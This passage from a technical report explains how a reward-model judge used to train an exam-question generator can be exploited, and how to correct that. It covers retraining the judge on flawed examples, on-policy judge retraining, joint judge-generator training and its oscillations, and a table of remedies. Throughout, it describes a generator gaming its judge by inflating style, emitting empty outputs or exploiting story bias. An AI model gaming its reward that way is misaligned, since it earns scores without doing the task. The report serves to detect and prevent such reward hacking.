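The publisher can make similar examples by copying good exam questions and adding a flaw to each copy, such as a wrong answer key, a clue that reveals the answer, or a long, irrelevant story. A program or a language model can do most of this, so the main effort is retraining the judge. But if every story question in the new data is bad, the judge may learn to reject all story questions. The data therefore needs good ones too, ideally with a good and a bad version of the same story.

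### Retraining the judge as the generator changes

Known failures cover only what the publisher has already seen. A generator writes new kinds of questions as it trains, and the judge needs examples of those too. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, tried to provide them without new human labels. After a normal PPO run, their 7-billion-parameter model wrote ten answers to each instruction, and a program grouped the answers by meaning. If one group was large enough, they labelled its highest-scoring answer as preferred and a random answer from another group as rejected. They retrained the judge on these pairs and the original human comparisons, then trained the model again from its starting point.

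The win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 46.8% to 50.2% with simulated graders and, in a separate experiment, from 55.1% to 57.4% with human graders. The evidence is modest because each figure, based on 805 test instructions, has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, though Lang and colleagues also found gains on two smaller test sets. The method would be a poor choice for a data generator because it trains the judge to give higher scores to whatever the generator writes most often, which would speed up the loss of variety.

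*West-of-N*, by Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), retrains the judge on pairs chosen by its own scores. The model writes 64 answers to a prompt, and the answers the judge scores highest and lowest form a new training pair. Retraining raised the judges' accuracy on human comparisons by up to 2.3%, more than the roughly 1% that earlier work gained by doubling the amount of human data. The gains were larger when the original judge was better.

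Pace and colleagues prove that if the judge's estimated preference probabilities are never wrong by more than *ε*, a pair from a very large sample has the right label with probability at least 1 − 2*ε*. If *ε* is 0.1, that is at least 80%. But a blind spot makes *ε* large, which weakens the guarantee. If 5% of questions have a clinical story, 96% of samples of 64 contain at least one. A judge that overrates stories would therefore rank a story question best nearly every time, and retraining would strengthen the bias.

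Only outside labels can correct such a bias. Teachers could compare high-scoring questions from the current checkpoint with ordinary ones for the same textbook section, because the judge's errors on high-scoring questions do the most harm. At one minute each, 500 comparisons take a little over eight hours per round of retraining. The publisher should keep the old comparisons in the training data, or the retrained judge may start rewarding tricks it had learned to reject.

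### Training judge and generator together

Joint training keeps updating the judge while the generator learns. RL-Tango, a 2025 system by Zha and colleagues, jointly trains a solver and a judge of the solver's steps, using correct answers to mathematics problems. On the five benchmarks that it shares with *ScalePRM*, its solver averages 49.5%, compared with 48.9% for the solver that Rahman and colleagues trained against a fixed judge. These figures come from different papers, but they show no clear advantage for joint training.

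A data generator has no answer key, so the judge would usually be a discriminator that learns from real exam questions and the generator's latest output. The two can chase each other. Take the earlier example, in which 5% of real questions but 30% of generated ones open with a story, and suppose the reward for each kind of question is

log( share among real questions / share among generated questions )

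Let *η* be the generator's step size between two updates of the judge, so that the log-odds of a story change by *η* times the difference in reward. In this simple model, each round multiplies the difference between the generator's log-odds and the real log-odds by 1 − *η*. The values in the table hold if the judge learns perfectly after every round.

| Round | Share of stories, *η* = 0.5 | Share of stories, *η* = 2.5 |
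|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 13% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 8% | 85% |
| 3 | 6% | under 0.01% |

The share of stories approaches 5% when the generator is updated in small steps. If the steps are too large, the generator overshoots, the judge starts to score stories higher because they have become rare, and the share swings more widely with each round. Training the generator less between judge updates prevents this. Keeping older outputs in the judge's training data should also dampen the swings.

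A discriminator can also stop giving useful rewards without any swings. If it learns too fast, it may identify every generated question by a small punctuation pattern and give them all a near-zero probability of being real. The remaining differences between scores are mostly noise, which GRPO then magnifies. At the other extreme, once the generator matches the real questions, the best possible discriminator gives every question a probability of 50%, so the generator can learn nothing more from it, even if the real questions were mediocre.

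Joint training also makes the judge score useless for monitoring. The judge changes between step 100 and step 300, so a higher score at step 300 may mean only that the judge has become more lenient. The publisher needs a separate, fixed judge for monitoring, in addition to the compute for training two models.

### Matching remedies to failures

No experiment has compared all these remedies on one data generator. The order in this table rests on cost and on the evidence above.

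| Failure | Try first | If it persists | Unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated style: long openings, learned wording | A penalty outside the normal length range | Matched good and bad examples for the judge, then teachers' comparisons of high-scoring questions | More judges with the same taste |
| Empty outputs | A gate that requires a question, answer options and a key | Empty and cut-off outputs in the judge's training data | A larger judge, or repeated votes by one judge |
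| Loss of variety | Prompts that fix the topic, with selection within each prompt | An anchor that covers all topics, and a penalty for near-duplicates | Retraining the judge to prefer the most common outputs |
| Drift from the real distribution | An anchor of realistic texts | A discriminator that learns along with the generator, with small steps between updates | A gate that checks only the requested attributes |
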